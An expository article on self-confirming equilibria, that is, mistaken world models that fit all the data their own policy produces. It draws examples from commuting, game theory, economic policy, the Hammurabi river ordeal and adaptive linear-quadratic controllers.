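# Self-confirming equilibria: wrong world models that match all the data their own policy generates

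## A model, the policy chosen from it, and the data that policy produces

A self-confirming equilibrium pairs a belief about how the world works with a policy that is the best one available if the belief is true. The belief is correct about all the data the policy produces, but it may be badly wrong about everything else. The term comes from game theory, but the same situation can arise wherever someone learns about the world only by acting in it, and economists and control engineers have also studied it.

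The belief takes the form of a *world model*, a rule that predicts what follows from each action in each state. An agent uses it to choose or check its actions. In *World Models*, a survey of machine-learning work on the subject, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write such a model as the conditional probability of each next state, observation and reward, given the present state and an action. A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state. The two can look alike in software, so *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey focused on robots, defines a world model by its function, which is to predict how the surroundings may change under a given sequence of actions. It classes a system that turns images and instructions directly into movements as primarily a policy. World models and policies don't have to be software. A commuter's idea of how long each road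 takes is a world model, and the habit of taking the quicker one is a policy.

### The loop

An agent that learns while it acts goes round the same four steps:

1. It fits a model to the data it has.
2. It works out which policy would do best if that model were true.
3. It follows that policy and records what happens.
4. It adds the new records to the old ones, refits the model, and returns to step 2.

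In the loop above, the model determines the policy, and the policy determines which records exist. In much of ordinary statistics, by contrast, the analyst's beliefs do not affect the sample. A pollster's opinion about an election, for example, does not alter which voters answer the phone. Observations gathered while the policy under study is choosing the actions are called *closed-loop data*. They cover only the *visited states*, meaning the state-action pairs that the policy reaches with positive probability. All other state-action pairs are *off-path*.

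In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this loop to large language models. The model's response is the action, and the user's feedback or a reward signal is the consequence. They compare the loop's two steps, learning and then choosing, to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how its environment behaves and uses what it has learned to plan.

### Two routes to work

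Suppose a driver believes that route A takes 30 minutes and route B takes 45. She is right about A, but B takes 20.

She takes A, and the trip lasts 30 minutes, as she expected. Refitting the model changes nothing, so she takes A again the next day. After a thousand trips, her records contain a thousand travel times for A and none for B. If traffic varies a little from day to day, her estimate for A has become very precise. But she still loses ten minutes on every trip because her estimate for B has not changed.

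Any belief that B takes more than 30 minutes leads to the same behavior and the same records as her belief that it takes 45. But if she believed that B took 15 minutes when it really took 40, she would drive it, see how long it took, and go back to A. Her experience therefore corrects her beliefs about the road she is not taking only when they are too optimistic.

Something close to this seems to have happened in London. On February 5 and 6, 2014, a strike closed 171 of the Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular morning commuters before and after the strike. Of these, 6,946 had made the identical journey on all ten working days before it. By the last working day of the sample, the share of this group who had switched journeys was 5.4 percentage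 points higher among those who had departed from their usual journey during the strike than among those who hadn't. Other ways of deciding whom the strike had affected gave differences of 1.2 to 2.8 points, which the researchers think are too low because those methods put some affected people in the comparison group.

Both routes were available before and after the strike, which suggests that some people had settled on a worse one without knowing it. The evidence about their beliefs is indirect, because the records cover only journeys, and people who vary their route during a strike may be more willing to vary it anyway. But the effect was stronger for commuters from areas where the schematic Tube map distorts distances most, as one would expect if mistaken beliefs were part of the cause.

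### The definition

Write T for the way the world truly works, M for the agent's model and p for its policy. Let V(p, M) be the average payoff that p would earn if the world worked as M describes. Let Obs(p, M) be the probability distribution, in that same imagined world, of everything the agent would observe while following p. Then p and M form a self-confirming pair if two conditions hold:

- Optimality: V(p, M) ≥ V(q, M) for every available policy q.
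- Data match: Obs(p, M) = Obs(p, T).

When the data match, M and T are *indistinguishable under* p. The definition does not require M to equal T. The true model and its best policy also satisfy both conditions, so fully informed behavior is a special case.

A policy that is optimal under the driver's model will not last if the model doesn't match her data. Suppose she believes, as before, that A takes 30 minutes and B takes 45, but A really takes 50. Taking A is the best choice given her beliefs, but every trip takes longer than she expects. Her estimate for A climbs until it passes 45, and then she tries B and discovers that it takes 20. A policy also will not last if the model matches her data but recommends a different policy. Suppose A does take 30 minutes and she drives it every day, but she believes that B takes 25. Her records agree with her model, but the model recommends B, so once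 she acts on it she leaves A and learns how long B really takes. Both conditions must hold for her to have no reason to change her model or her policy.

*A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022) states the same two conditions for a single decision maker, but its agent spreads probability over many candidate models instead of holding one. The data match requires all of that probability to lie on models that are indistinguishable from the truth under the chosen action, though the true model may get none of it. The paper also shows that averaging the candidates into a single model preserves the equilibrium, provided the agent allows for that average as a possible model, so the simpler version with one M loses little. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) keeps separate best-response and consistency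 conditions for players who worry that all their models may be wrong. These players also judge alternatives by beliefs formed on-path, because they have no experience of off-path actions.

Battigalli and colleagues show that, as long as the agent observes its payoffs, V(p, M) equals V(p, T) in any self-confirming equilibrium, so the policy earns on average exactly what the agent expects. Comparing the driver's forecasts with her travel times would therefore reveal no error. Her errors are all in the values she assigns to policies she does not follow.

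The other result is that the trap cannot occur if what the agent learns does not depend on what it does. In that case, every self-confirming action is truly the best one. A radio station that reported accurate times for both roads would be enough to get the driver out of the trap.

Their running example is a monopolist who does not know how strong demand is. The price equals an unknown number θ, plus some noise, minus the quantity produced. With illustrative figures of 10 for the true θ and 6 for the cost per unit, the best output is 2 units, which sell at an average price of 8 and earn an average total profit of 4. A firm that expects θ to be below 6 sees no profit in producing, so it produces nothing and never observes a price. Any positive output, kept up for long enough, would reveal θ. If a prior commitment forces the firm to produce even a small minimum quantity, the pessimistic belief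 cannot last, and only the truly best output is self-confirming.

### Likelihood and KL divergence

In the two-route example, a single trip down B would distinguish the wrong model from the right one. But outcomes are usually noisy, and a wrong model can produce the same observation as the right one by chance, so we need a measure of how strongly data count against a model.

Battigalli and colleagues give another example. An urn holds 90 balls: 45 black, 35 green and 10 yellow. A player who doesn't know how many there are of each color bets on one color each round, and after the draw she learns only whether she won. If she always bets on green, she wins 7 times in 18 on average, and in the long run she learns that 35 balls are green but not how the other 55 divide between black and yellow. If she thinks that 28 are black and 27 yellow, green looks like the best color and she keeps betting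 on it, even though black would win half the time.

The *likelihood* of a model is the probability it assigns to the observed data. Two models can be compared by the ratio of their likelihoods. While she bets on green, a win has probability 7/18 under both the true contents and her mistaken model, so the ratio is 1 after every round, win or lose. If she bet on black instead, a win would have probability 1/2 under the true contents and about 0.31 under her model. Each win would then be 1.6 times as probable under the truth as under her model, and each loss only 0.73 times as probable. A single loss would count slightly in favor of the wrong model, but over many independent rounds the ratios multiply, and their product would increasingly favor the truth.

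The *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how fast it does so. For a true distribution P and a rival Q,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, averaged over data that P really generates, and Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, recommends this link with likelihood as the way to understand a formula that is hard to read by itself. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. An outcome twice as probable under P as under Q gives one bit of evidence for P, to use the illustration in *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence*.

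For bets on black, the divergence between the truth and the player's model is about 0.11 bits per round. A hundred rounds would typically yield about 11 bits of evidence, or odds of roughly 2,200 to 1 in favor of the truth. For bets on green, the divergence is exactly zero.

This gives a second way to write the data match. Compute the divergence between truth and model separately for each action, then average it, weighting each action by how often the policy takes it. The models match on the policy's data when that average is zero. An action the policy never takes has a weight of zero, so the model can be as wrong about it as one likes. (If none of the agent's candidate models brings the average down to zero, those with the smallest average take over the same role, which leads to Berk-Nash equilibrium.)

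### Sparse data, biased reasoning and self-fulfilling prophecy

The driver's belief about B would survive even an infinite number of trips on A. Battigalli and colleagues show that once a belief satisfies the data match, Bayesian updating leaves it unchanged after any observation the agent thinks possible. The likelihood ratio between the surviving models is 1, so more data of the same kind doesn't favor any of them. She would learn more about B from one trip on it than from a million trips on A.

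The driver also doesn't reason badly about the data she has. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) uses the term to mean seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor an existing belief. People discount inconvenient facts, or remember them as more convenient than they were. The driver does none of this, and a perfect statistician with the same beliefs about the two roads and the same records would be in the same position.

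One laboratory task comes close. Peter Wason gave people three numbers, such as 2-4-6, and asked them to find the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then proposed only successive even numbers. If the rule was "numbers increasing in size", every answer was yes, so they could not find out that their guess was too narrow. As with the driver, their choices kept them from seeing contrary evidence. But their only task was to find the rule, and they chose their tests poorly for that. They also tended to take the repeated yeses as strong support for their guess. The driver chooses roads to get to work, and if she updates correctly, she concludes nothing about B from a good trip on A.

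In a self-fulfilling prophecy, the belief becomes true. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, traces the term to the sociologist Robert Merton, who coined it in 1948 and illustrated it with a run on a bank. Depositors believe that the bank is insolvent, they withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. Biggs's test is to ask what would have happened under a different belief. If the depositors had stayed calm, the bank would have stayed solvent. By this test, the driver's belief about Route B is not self-fulfilling, because the route takes 20 minutes whatever she thinks of it. Her belief was false at the start and remains false, and her behavior keeps her from finding out.

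The two can be hard to tell apart, because in both cases predictions keep matching results. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer center that has been giving radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer. It builds a model that predicts survival from the speed of tumor growth, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumors, who are predicted to live longer. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the patients who lose the treatment die sooner than they did before. The survival gap between the groups widens, and the model separates long survivors from short ones at least as well as before.

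This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the policy helped make the prediction come true. The center could also discover the harm from its own files by comparing the survival of patients with fast-growing tumors before and after the change. A check on predictive accuracy does not include that comparison. The driver cannot make an equivalent comparison because her files contain no trip on route B.

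## Self-confirming equilibrium in game theory

The driver's false belief was about a road, but in a game the unknown is usually how other people would react to a move that a player never makes. For example, a firm that has never cut its price may be wrong about whether its rival would match a cut.

Game theorists came to this problem by asking why anyone should expect a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' actual strategies. A common answer is that people who play the same game many times learn what the others do. Battigalli (2026), in *Non-Nash Probabilistic Equilibria*, points out that learning supports only the weaker conclusion that behavior, once it settles down, forms a self-confirming equilibrium.

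### Correct beliefs along the path of play

A game tree lists every possible sequence of moves. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, and each endpoint gives everyone's payoff. Sometimes a player must move without knowing exactly what has happened so far, and the branching points she can't tell apart form an *information set*. A strategy specifies an action at each of a player's information sets, including those that never come up. The path of play consists of the points that the players' strategies reach with positive probability.

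Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, gave the concept its name and its general form. In the simplest version, a set of strategies is a self-confirming equilibrium if each player has a belief about the others' strategies such that:

- her own strategy maximizes her expected payoff given that belief, and
- the belief is correct at every information set on the path of play.

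Nash equilibrium has the same best-response condition, but it requires the belief to be correct at every information set, including those that play never reaches. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore self-confirming, but some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash.

With one player and only chance as an opponent, these conditions reduce to the data match and optimality of the previous section. The literature on that case calls them "confirmed beliefs" and "subjective best reply". The one-person case also has a firmer basis in learning, because a Bayesian agent who faces fixed, unknown probabilities will almost surely settle on some action and belief. Several people learning about each other may instead cycle, because each one's changes in behavior alter what the others see.

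Fudenberg and Kamada (2015), in *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium*, trace the idea to work done before it had its name. Frank Hahn described firms that misjudge demand at prices they don't charge in 1977, and Battigalli's 1987 undergraduate dissertation defined a version for games. They also point out that the 1993 definition assumes everyone sees how each round ends. In a sealed-bid auction, bidders may learn only the winning price and who won. Their beliefs then have to match less data, so more false beliefs can survive.

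The definition still rules out many outcomes. Fudenberg and Levine's (2009) survey *Learning and Equilibrium* gives the example of purely speculative trade. If people trade only because each expects to profit at the other's expense, someone must lose on average, and the losers will notice that they were wrong to expect a profit.

### Two partners who disagree about an arbitrator

Battigalli showed that in two-player games, if the players know the odds of any chance moves, his version of the concept leads to the same outcomes as Nash equilibrium. He conjectured that this would also hold with more players, but in 1988 Fudenberg and David Kreps found a three-player game in which it doesn't. The payoffs used here come from *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999), with a story added here to make them easier to follow.

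Ann and Bob are business partners. Ann can carry on with the partnership or file a complaint, and if she carries on, Bob has the same choice. If neither complains, Ann, Bob and the arbitrator they keep on retainer each get 1. If either complains, the arbitrator must rule without knowing who filed. A ruling for Ann gives her 3 and Bob nothing, and a ruling for Bob gives him 3 and Ann nothing.

Suppose Ann is sure that the arbitrator would rule for Bob, and Bob is sure that the arbitrator would rule for Ann. Each expects to get nothing from a complaint, so they both carry on, and the arbitrator never has to rule. Both see what they expected. They could go on like this forever, although at least one of them must be wrong about the arbitrator.

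No Nash equilibrium has this outcome. Let q be the probability that the arbitrator would rule for Ann. Ann is willing to carry on only if 3q ≤ 1, so q can be at most 1/3. Bob is willing only if 3(1 − q) ≤ 1, so q must be at least 2/3. No value of q satisfies both conditions, so if Ann and Bob agreed about the arbitrator, one of them would file.

### When the outcomes coincide with Nash outcomes

To see why Battigalli's result holds for two players, suppose that Ann avoids a move because she wrongly expects Bob to respond harshly. Since she never makes the move, Bob's plan for responding to it doesn't affect his payoff. We can therefore change that plan to call for the harsh response. Both players still make the same moves, but Ann's belief is now true and the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

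Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique*, list four situations in which a self-confirming equilibrium can have an outcome that no Nash equilibrium has. In each of them, this kind of rewriting fails:

- Two players disagree about a third, as Ann and Bob do. No single plan for the arbitrator can make both beliefs true.
- A player thinks that her opponents' unobserved actions would be correlated. An entrepreneur might stay out of a market for fear that two rivals would both cut prices or both hold them, when in fact they decide independently. There may be no pair of independent strategies that would justify staying out.
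- Different people in the same role hold different beliefs. Say that a safe option pays 1, and a risky one pays 2 because of how the other side really responds. Some people know this and take the risk, while others expect the risky option to pay 0 and never try it. The response to the risky option is on the path of play, so we can't rewrite it to suit the pessimists.
- The players have to learn the odds of chance moves from experience. We can rewrite an opponent's plan, but not the travel time on route B. The driver's case belongs here.

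The 1993 paper dealt with the first three by imposing conditions on beliefs. *Unitary* beliefs, one for each role, rule out differences among people in the same position. *Independent* beliefs rule out imagined correlation. *Consistency* rules out the disagreement about a third player. It requires each player to be right even at information sets off the path of play, if others could reach them by deviating while she keeps to her own strategy. A complaint from Bob would bring the arbitrator into play while Ann carried on, so Ann would have to be right about the arbitrator. Bob would have to be right for the same reason, so the two would have to agree.

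Fudenberg and Levine claimed in their Theorem 4 that these conditions together guarantee a Nash outcome. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample and proved a corrected theorem with a more demanding version of consistency. The consequence that matters most in practice still holds. In games with *observed deviators*, where any unexpected position reveals who departed from expected play, unitary and independent beliefs are enough to guarantee a Nash outcome. Two-player games and games in which everyone sees all earlier moves have this property. If the arbitrator knew who had complained, she could plan to rule against that person, whoever it was. Ann and Bob would then both be right, and carrying on would be a Nash outcome.

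In a game with a single round of simultaneous moves, every information set is on the path of play. Self-confirming equilibrium and Nash equilibrium therefore coincide, as long as every player sees what the others did.

### An investment policy that looks better than it is

False beliefs can do harm even when the outcome is a Nash outcome. In one example from the 2009 paper on the Lucas critique, two countries, East and West, want foreign investment. Each can grant investors a monopoly or make them compete. A single multinational has two units to invest and can split them between the countries, put both in one, or keep its money.

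| Policy where the unit is invested | Country's gain | Investor's gain | Total welfare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monopoly | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Competition | 3 | 1 | 4 |

A unit that isn't invested yields nothing for anyone. An international agency sets policy for both countries and cares only about total welfare. It tells them to grant monopolies, and 90% of the time both do. The other 10% of the time, exactly one country has a socialist government that refuses, and the investor puts both units in the other country.

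After some years the agency's econometricians look at the data. Countries that refused monopolies received no investment, so their estimated welfare is 0. For countries that granted them, the paper gives welfare of 3 in 90% of cases and 6 in the other 10%, an average of 3.3. Averaging over countries instead of years would give about 3.16, because years with a refusal contain only one monopoly-granting country. Either way, monopolies look much better than refusal, and the agency keeps them.

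If neither country granted a monopoly, though, the investor would have no better option abroad. It would still earn 1 on each unit, more than by keeping its money, so it would continue to invest, and welfare would be 4 per country. The data contain no such case. When one country refuses alone, its investment moves to its neighbor and the two countries' combined welfare stays at 6, but the agency mistakes this move for a loss.

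Unlike the driver, who had no data on the alternative, the agency seems to have some, and those data make its mistake more convincing. Fudenberg and Levine describe such an equilibrium as robust to small discoveries, though not to the discovery of the whole truth. They also consider the case where each country independently turns socialist with probability 10%. Both countries would then refuse about 1% of the time, so the agency would slowly get informative data.

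### Errors that lead to their own correction

The econometrician Robert Lucas warned of a different kind of policy mistake. A relationship estimated under one policy may break down when the policy changes, because people change their behavior in response. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with a peasant and a dictator. The peasant can eat his seed corn, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and harvest 4. After the harvest, the dictator can take 1 unit or all 4, but she has committed to taking all 4 only in wartime, and war comes half the time. The peasant expects 1.5 from planting, so he plants, and the dictator collects 2.5 on average.

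An econometrician then notices that high taxes bring in 4 and low taxes only 1, and recommends high taxes all the time. The dictator agrees, the peasant stops planting, and revenue falls to zero.

The dictator and the agency both held false beliefs about a policy they weren't using, but the dictator soon found out. The argument for expecting this difference has four premises:

1. Long use has shown what the current policy yields.
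2. The policymaker switches to an alternative only if she believes it would do better.
3. Data on the alternative arise only while it is in use.
4. Enough such data will correct a false belief about it.

If she overrates the alternative, she adopts it, gets disappointing results, and eventually goes back. If she underrates it, she never adopts it and so never gets the data that would correct her, which means a good policy can stay unused indefinitely. The driver's beliefs about route B followed the same pattern.

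Agents can often learn about an action without fully adopting it. The firms Hahn describes keep their prices fixed because they wrongly expect any change to reduce profits. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that real firms could hold this belief for long, because inflation and competition constantly shift real prices a little. If profits respond smoothly to price, a firm should be able to learn from these small shifts which direction raises profits, at least until it reaches a local maximum.

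Governments get less help from small changes. In a model of taxation based on work by Alberto Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos, a government that redistributes heavily sees little investment and concludes that income is mostly luck. It believes that investment would stay low even if it redistributed less. With the payoffs in the 2009 paper, it gets 1.5 from its current policy, expects 1 from a less redistributive one, and would really get 2. A modest reform should reveal some of this, but investment takes time to respond and many other things affect output, so the lesson could take a long time to emerge. (Governments that fit a mistaken trade-off between inflation and unemployment are the best-known case.)

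Laboratory games give some idea of how much money people lose because of untested beliefs. In ultimatum bargaining, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who rejects an offer knows how much she is giving up, but a proposer who offers more than he needs to doesn't know how much he is losing, because he could find out only by offering less. Fudenberg and Levine report that these unknowing losses are three to five times as large as the responders' knowing ones. In the centipede game, where players take turns to stop or to let a growing pot grow further, people who stop too early unknowingly lose about seven times as much as generous players knowingly give away at the end. But subjects typically play only ten or so rounds, too few to estimate how often people reject each possible offer, so some of these losses might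 disappear with more practice.

### What patience changes

The premise about switching may also be false. A policymaker who cares about the future may try a policy she expects to be worse, in case it turns out to be better. Fudenberg and Levine study this with a *two-armed bandit*, a repeated choice between two options. The old policy always gives a payoff of 0. The new one gives +1 or −1 each period, with unknown odds. The policymaker's initial belief works like an imaginary record of past results. For example, a record of three successes and two failures implies an expected payoff of 0.2.

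The discount factor δ measures patience. A payoff one period from now counts δ times as much as the same payoff today. Learning effectiveness, λ, is the discounted share of time that the decision maker spends on the policy that is really better. If the new policy's true average payoff is m, her loss from not knowing this is (1 − λ)|m|. Fudenberg and Levine ran 10,000 simulations for each case and found these values of λ:

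| Size of true payoff | Size of expected payoff | δ | λ if the new policy is overrated | λ if it is underrated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.392 | 0.506 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.706 | 0.965 |

An overrated policy has a positive expected payoff and a negative true one, and an underrated policy has the opposite signs.

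In the first row, an impatient decision maker loses about 0.18 per period by overrating the new policy and 0.20 by underrating it. Underrating is worse because she never tries the policy. With δ at 0.9, overrating is worse, with a loss of about 0.12 compared with 0.10 for underrating. Because she is more patient, she gives an overrated policy a longer trial and loses something in every period of it. She is also willing to try an underrated policy, and she gains from that trial on average because the policy is the better one.

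She can still end up with the wrong policy. In the second row, her first try at the underrated policy fails with probability 0.4, and that one failure sends her back to the old policy for good. In the fourth row, her belief is so pessimistic that she never tries the underrated policy, even with δ at 0.9, so λ stays at zero. Patience reverses the ranking only if she is patient enough, given her belief, to try the underrated policy at least once.

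The calculation also assumes that trying the new policy reveals its true effects, which the investment agency couldn't count on. If it tested competition in East alone, all the investment would go to West, and the trial would seem to confirm the agency's mistaken belief. To see the real effect of competition, it would have to change both countries' policies at once.

### The river ordeal in Hammurabi's code

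Patient players test some of their beliefs, but only within a limited distance of their usual behavior. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, explain the limit with the second law of Hammurabi's code, which required a person accused of a crime to leap into the river. If he sank, his accuser took his house. If he escaped unhurt, the accuser was put to death and lost his house to the accused. The law discourages false accusations only if people believe that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent.

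Telling people instead that lightning strikes criminals would require no accusers or judges, but Fudenberg and Levine argue that patient, rational people would soon see through the story. A young person has a whole life in which to profit from knowing whether crime is safe, so it makes sense to commit a few crimes and see. Most who try it find that lightning strikes them no more often than it strikes anyone else, so the deterrent fails.

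In their model of the river, by contrast, a young person who commits a crime faces a truthful accuser and a risk of drowning high enough that he learns, correctly, that crime leaves him worse off. The false belief is about what would happen if the accuser lied and named someone innocent. An accuser can test that belief only after a crime, and crimes are rare. Even if she discovered that the river drowns the innocent as often as the guilty, she might wait a long time to use the knowledge, so the experiment isn't worth the risk to her, however patient she is.

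The belief about lightning is one step off the path of play, since one person can test it by deviating. The belief about false accusations is two steps off, because testing it requires someone to commit a crime and then someone else to lie about it. Suppose that each player experiments with probability 1/t in period t. The expected number of experiments on the path is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit. A player who gets to move only when someone else experiments will run her own experiment with probability 1/t² in period t, so her expected number of experiments is only about 1.64, even over infinitely many periods.

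Fudenberg and Levine call the resulting concept *subgame-confirmed Nash equilibrium*. The strategies must form a Nash equilibrium, and the play that would follow any single deviation must be self-confirming. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, in a class of simple games, learning by very patient players can sustain any such equilibrium in which nobody would make a plainly bad choice at the last move.

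In a three-player game, a wrong belief about a move that is never reached can leave everyone worse off. The players move in turn, and each can stop the game or pass. Whoever stops it gets 1 and the others get 0. If all three pass, everyone gets 2. The third player would pass, but the second wrongly expects her to stop, so he plans to stop the game himself. The first player correctly predicts this and stops at once. The third player therefore never moves, and the second never learns that he was wrong about her.

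The code illustrates the theory more than it tests it. Fudenberg and Levine say their games are stylized and don't try to represent Babylonian law accurately. They also note the complication that the accuser may be the criminal. Such a person could create his own opportunities to make false accusations, and would have more reason to learn how the river really behaves.

### Knowing what the other players want

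So far, players have learned about each other only by watching. Knowing something about each other's aims can also rule out a false belief, without any experiment. If the investment agency knew that the multinational earns 1 by investing under competition and 0 by staying home, it could work out that the multinational will invest under competition, and so that abolishing both monopolies gives welfare of 4.

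Dekel and colleagues formalize this as *rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium*. Players' beliefs must still fit the observed path of play, and players must also believe that the others pursue their known payoffs and reason about everyone else in the same way.

Whether Ann and Bob's disagreement can survive depends on the arbitrator's payoffs. Suppose she gets 0 from ruling for Ann, x from ruling for Bob after a complaint by Ann, and y from ruling for Bob after a complaint by Bob. If x and y are both positive, she would always rule for Bob. Bob can work this out, so he files. If both are negative, Ann files. If one is positive and the other negative, the best ruling depends on who the arbitrator thinks has complained. Ann and Bob may disagree about what she would think, so their disagreement can survive even though they both know her payoffs exactly.

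The definition deliberately limits how much players may infer. After someone makes a move that nobody expected, it no longer requires the others to trust their earlier beliefs about that person's payoffs, because the surprise may mean those beliefs were wrong. As a result, knowing payoffs is enough to rule out false beliefs in two-stage games where everyone sees all earlier moves, but false beliefs can survive in longer games.

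Sometimes a player can also reason about what other people have had a chance to learn. In an example from Fudenberg and Kamada, two people play matching pennies, where the first wins if their coins match and the second wins if they differ. A third player can join or stay out. If she joins, she receives whatever the first player wins or loses, plus 0.1. If the two play only when she joins, they have had no practice, and she may stay out for fear that the first player would lose. But if they play every day whether she joins or not, she can infer that by now neither has an advantage. Joining is then worth 0.1 on average, so she should join, even though she has never seen them play.

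Dekel and colleagues suggest that experiments could test the importance of this kind of reasoning. Subjects who know nothing about each other's payoffs should sometimes settle into self-confirming equilibria that informed subjects would avoid. But knowing people's aims helps only with beliefs about people, so it would not help Hammurabi's accuser learn how often the river drowns the innocent.

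## Adaptive controllers that settle on the wrong parameters

Control engineers ran into the same problem in machines that regulate physical processes. An adaptive controller has to estimate how a process responds while regulating it. For example, a heating controller in an unfamiliar building has to learn how quickly the building loses heat and how strongly the heater warms it, using only data from periods when it was running the heating itself. This setting has no other players, and the equations are simple enough to work out exactly which wrong models can continue to fit the data and how much they worsen the controller's performance.

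### Control based on an estimate

Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and let u be the heating input, measured from its normal setting, so that a negative u means less heat. The standard textbook model is linear:

x′ = ax + bu + w,

where x′ is the next period's deviation and w is random noise with mean zero and variance 1. The number a is the share of a deviation that persists if nobody acts, and b is the effect of one unit of input. Each period costs x² + ru², where r is the price of using the input, and the aim is to keep the long-run average cost as low as possible. Engineers call this the *linear-quadratic* problem.

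If the designer knows a and b, the best policy is u = kx, where k is a fixed number called the *gain*. The lowest achievable average cost, J, solves

J = 1 + ra²J / (r + b²J).

J also measures the harm that a deviation does, because starting at x instead of at the target adds Jx² to the total future cost. The best input therefore minimizes ru² + J(ax + bu)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

rk = −bJ(a + bk), or k = −abJ / (r + b²J).

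Real systems usually have several state variables and inputs, so a and b become matrices A and B. *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Campi and Kumar, 1998) gives the formulas for that case.

A designer who doesn't know a and b can use *certainty equivalence*. On each pass through the learning loop, the controller applies the gain that would be best if its latest estimates were correct. These estimates usually come from least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors over a and b. When the noise is Gaussian, they are also the maximum-likelihood estimates.

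The difficulty appears when we substitute u = kx into the model:

x′ = (a + bk)x + w.

As long as k stays fixed, the data depend on a and b only through the sum a + bk, the *closed-loop coefficient*. Suppose that k is −0.5 and the data give a coefficient of 0.4. Then a = 0.9 and b = 1, a = 0.4 and b = 0, and a = 0.1 and b = −0.6 all fit equally well. More data would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate its two parts. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018), in *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, write that observing the state under a linear feedback can at best give an accurate estimate of this sum.

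A second value of k would give a second equation, and the two equations would determine a and b. An adaptive controller changes k while it is learning, so its early data contain some information about a and b separately. But as the estimates settle, k settles too, and new data stop adding that information.

### A heater wired backwards

Take r = 1 and suppose the designer has narrowed the possibilities to two models. In the first, a = 1 and b = 1, so deviations persist until the heater corrects them. In the second, which is the true model, a = 0.073 and b = −0.5. The room returns nearly to its target without help, and the heater is wired backwards, so turning it up cools the room.

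If the controller adopts the wrong model, the formulas give J = 1.618 and k = −0.618. When the room is 1 degree too warm, it sets the input to −0.618, and the model predicts an average deviation of 1 − 0.618 = 0.382 in the next period. The average deviation really is 0.382, but for a different reason. Without any input, it would have been only 0.073. The backwards heater then adds 0.309 degrees. (The exact value of the true a is 0.07295, which makes the two sums equal.)

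Both models therefore predict the same distribution of next states, whatever the present state is, and the likelihood ratio between them never moves again.

With this gain, the average cost per step is (1 + k²) / (1 − 0.382²), or about 1.618, as the wrong model predicts. The best controller for the true system has a gain of +0.029 and gives an average cost of about 1.004. Leaving the heater alone would give about 1.005, so nearly all the extra cost comes from the adjustments the controller makes to reduce deviations.

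The controller can easily end up here by chance. Suppose the room starts 1 degree too warm, the two models start with equal likelihood, and the controller applies no input in the first period. The true model predicts an average deviation of 0.073 in the next period, and the wrong one predicts 1. If noise pushes the result above the midpoint of 0.536, which happens about 32% of the time, the wrong model has the higher likelihood. The controller then switches to a gain of −0.618, and the wrong model keeps its lead permanently, however small that lead is.

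When the controller uses the true model's gain of 0.029, the data distinguish the two models. The wrong model predicts a closed-loop coefficient of 1.029, but the real one is 0.058, so each step yields on average about 0.68 bits of evidence for the true model. Noise could still make the wrong model look more likely early on, but this soon becomes very unlikely.

The frozen likelihood ratio may be only weak evidence for the wrong model, but a certainty-equivalent controller acts on the leading model in the same way whether its lead is tiny or overwhelming. It therefore doesn't deliberately try inputs that would distinguish the two models.

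### What the estimates converge to

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, proved a general result about this kind of learning in a controlled Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and action. Here they also depend on an unknown parameter α, whose true value α₀ is in a finite list of candidates. The designer chooses a policy φ(α) for each candidate in advance. At every step, the controller computes the maximum-likelihood estimate of α and takes the action that the matching policy prescribes.

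Write p(y | x, u, α) for the probability of moving from state x to state y after action u. Borkar and Varaiya showed that the estimate converges to some value α* for which

p(y | x, u, α*) = p(y | x, u, α₀), where u is the action that φ(α*) prescribes in state x.

This is the data match condition in the definition of self-confirming equilibrium. If the designer has chosen the best policy for each candidate, the optimality condition also holds, so the controller always ends in a self-confirming pair. That pair need not contain the true parameter, and chance can affect which pair the controller reaches.

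The controller converges because a candidate can't keep the highest likelihood while making wrong predictions about its own policy. Each time the controller returns to that policy, it collects evidence against the candidate at a rate given by the KL divergence. With finitely many candidates, all those that mispredict their own policies eventually become permanently less likely than the true one.

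Petr Mandl proved in 1974 that the estimate does converge to the truth if any two candidates disagree about the consequences of whatever action the controller takes. In *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning*, Mete, Singh and Kumar call this condition very restrictive, because even a choice between slot machines violates it. Two candidates can agree about the first machine and differ about the second.

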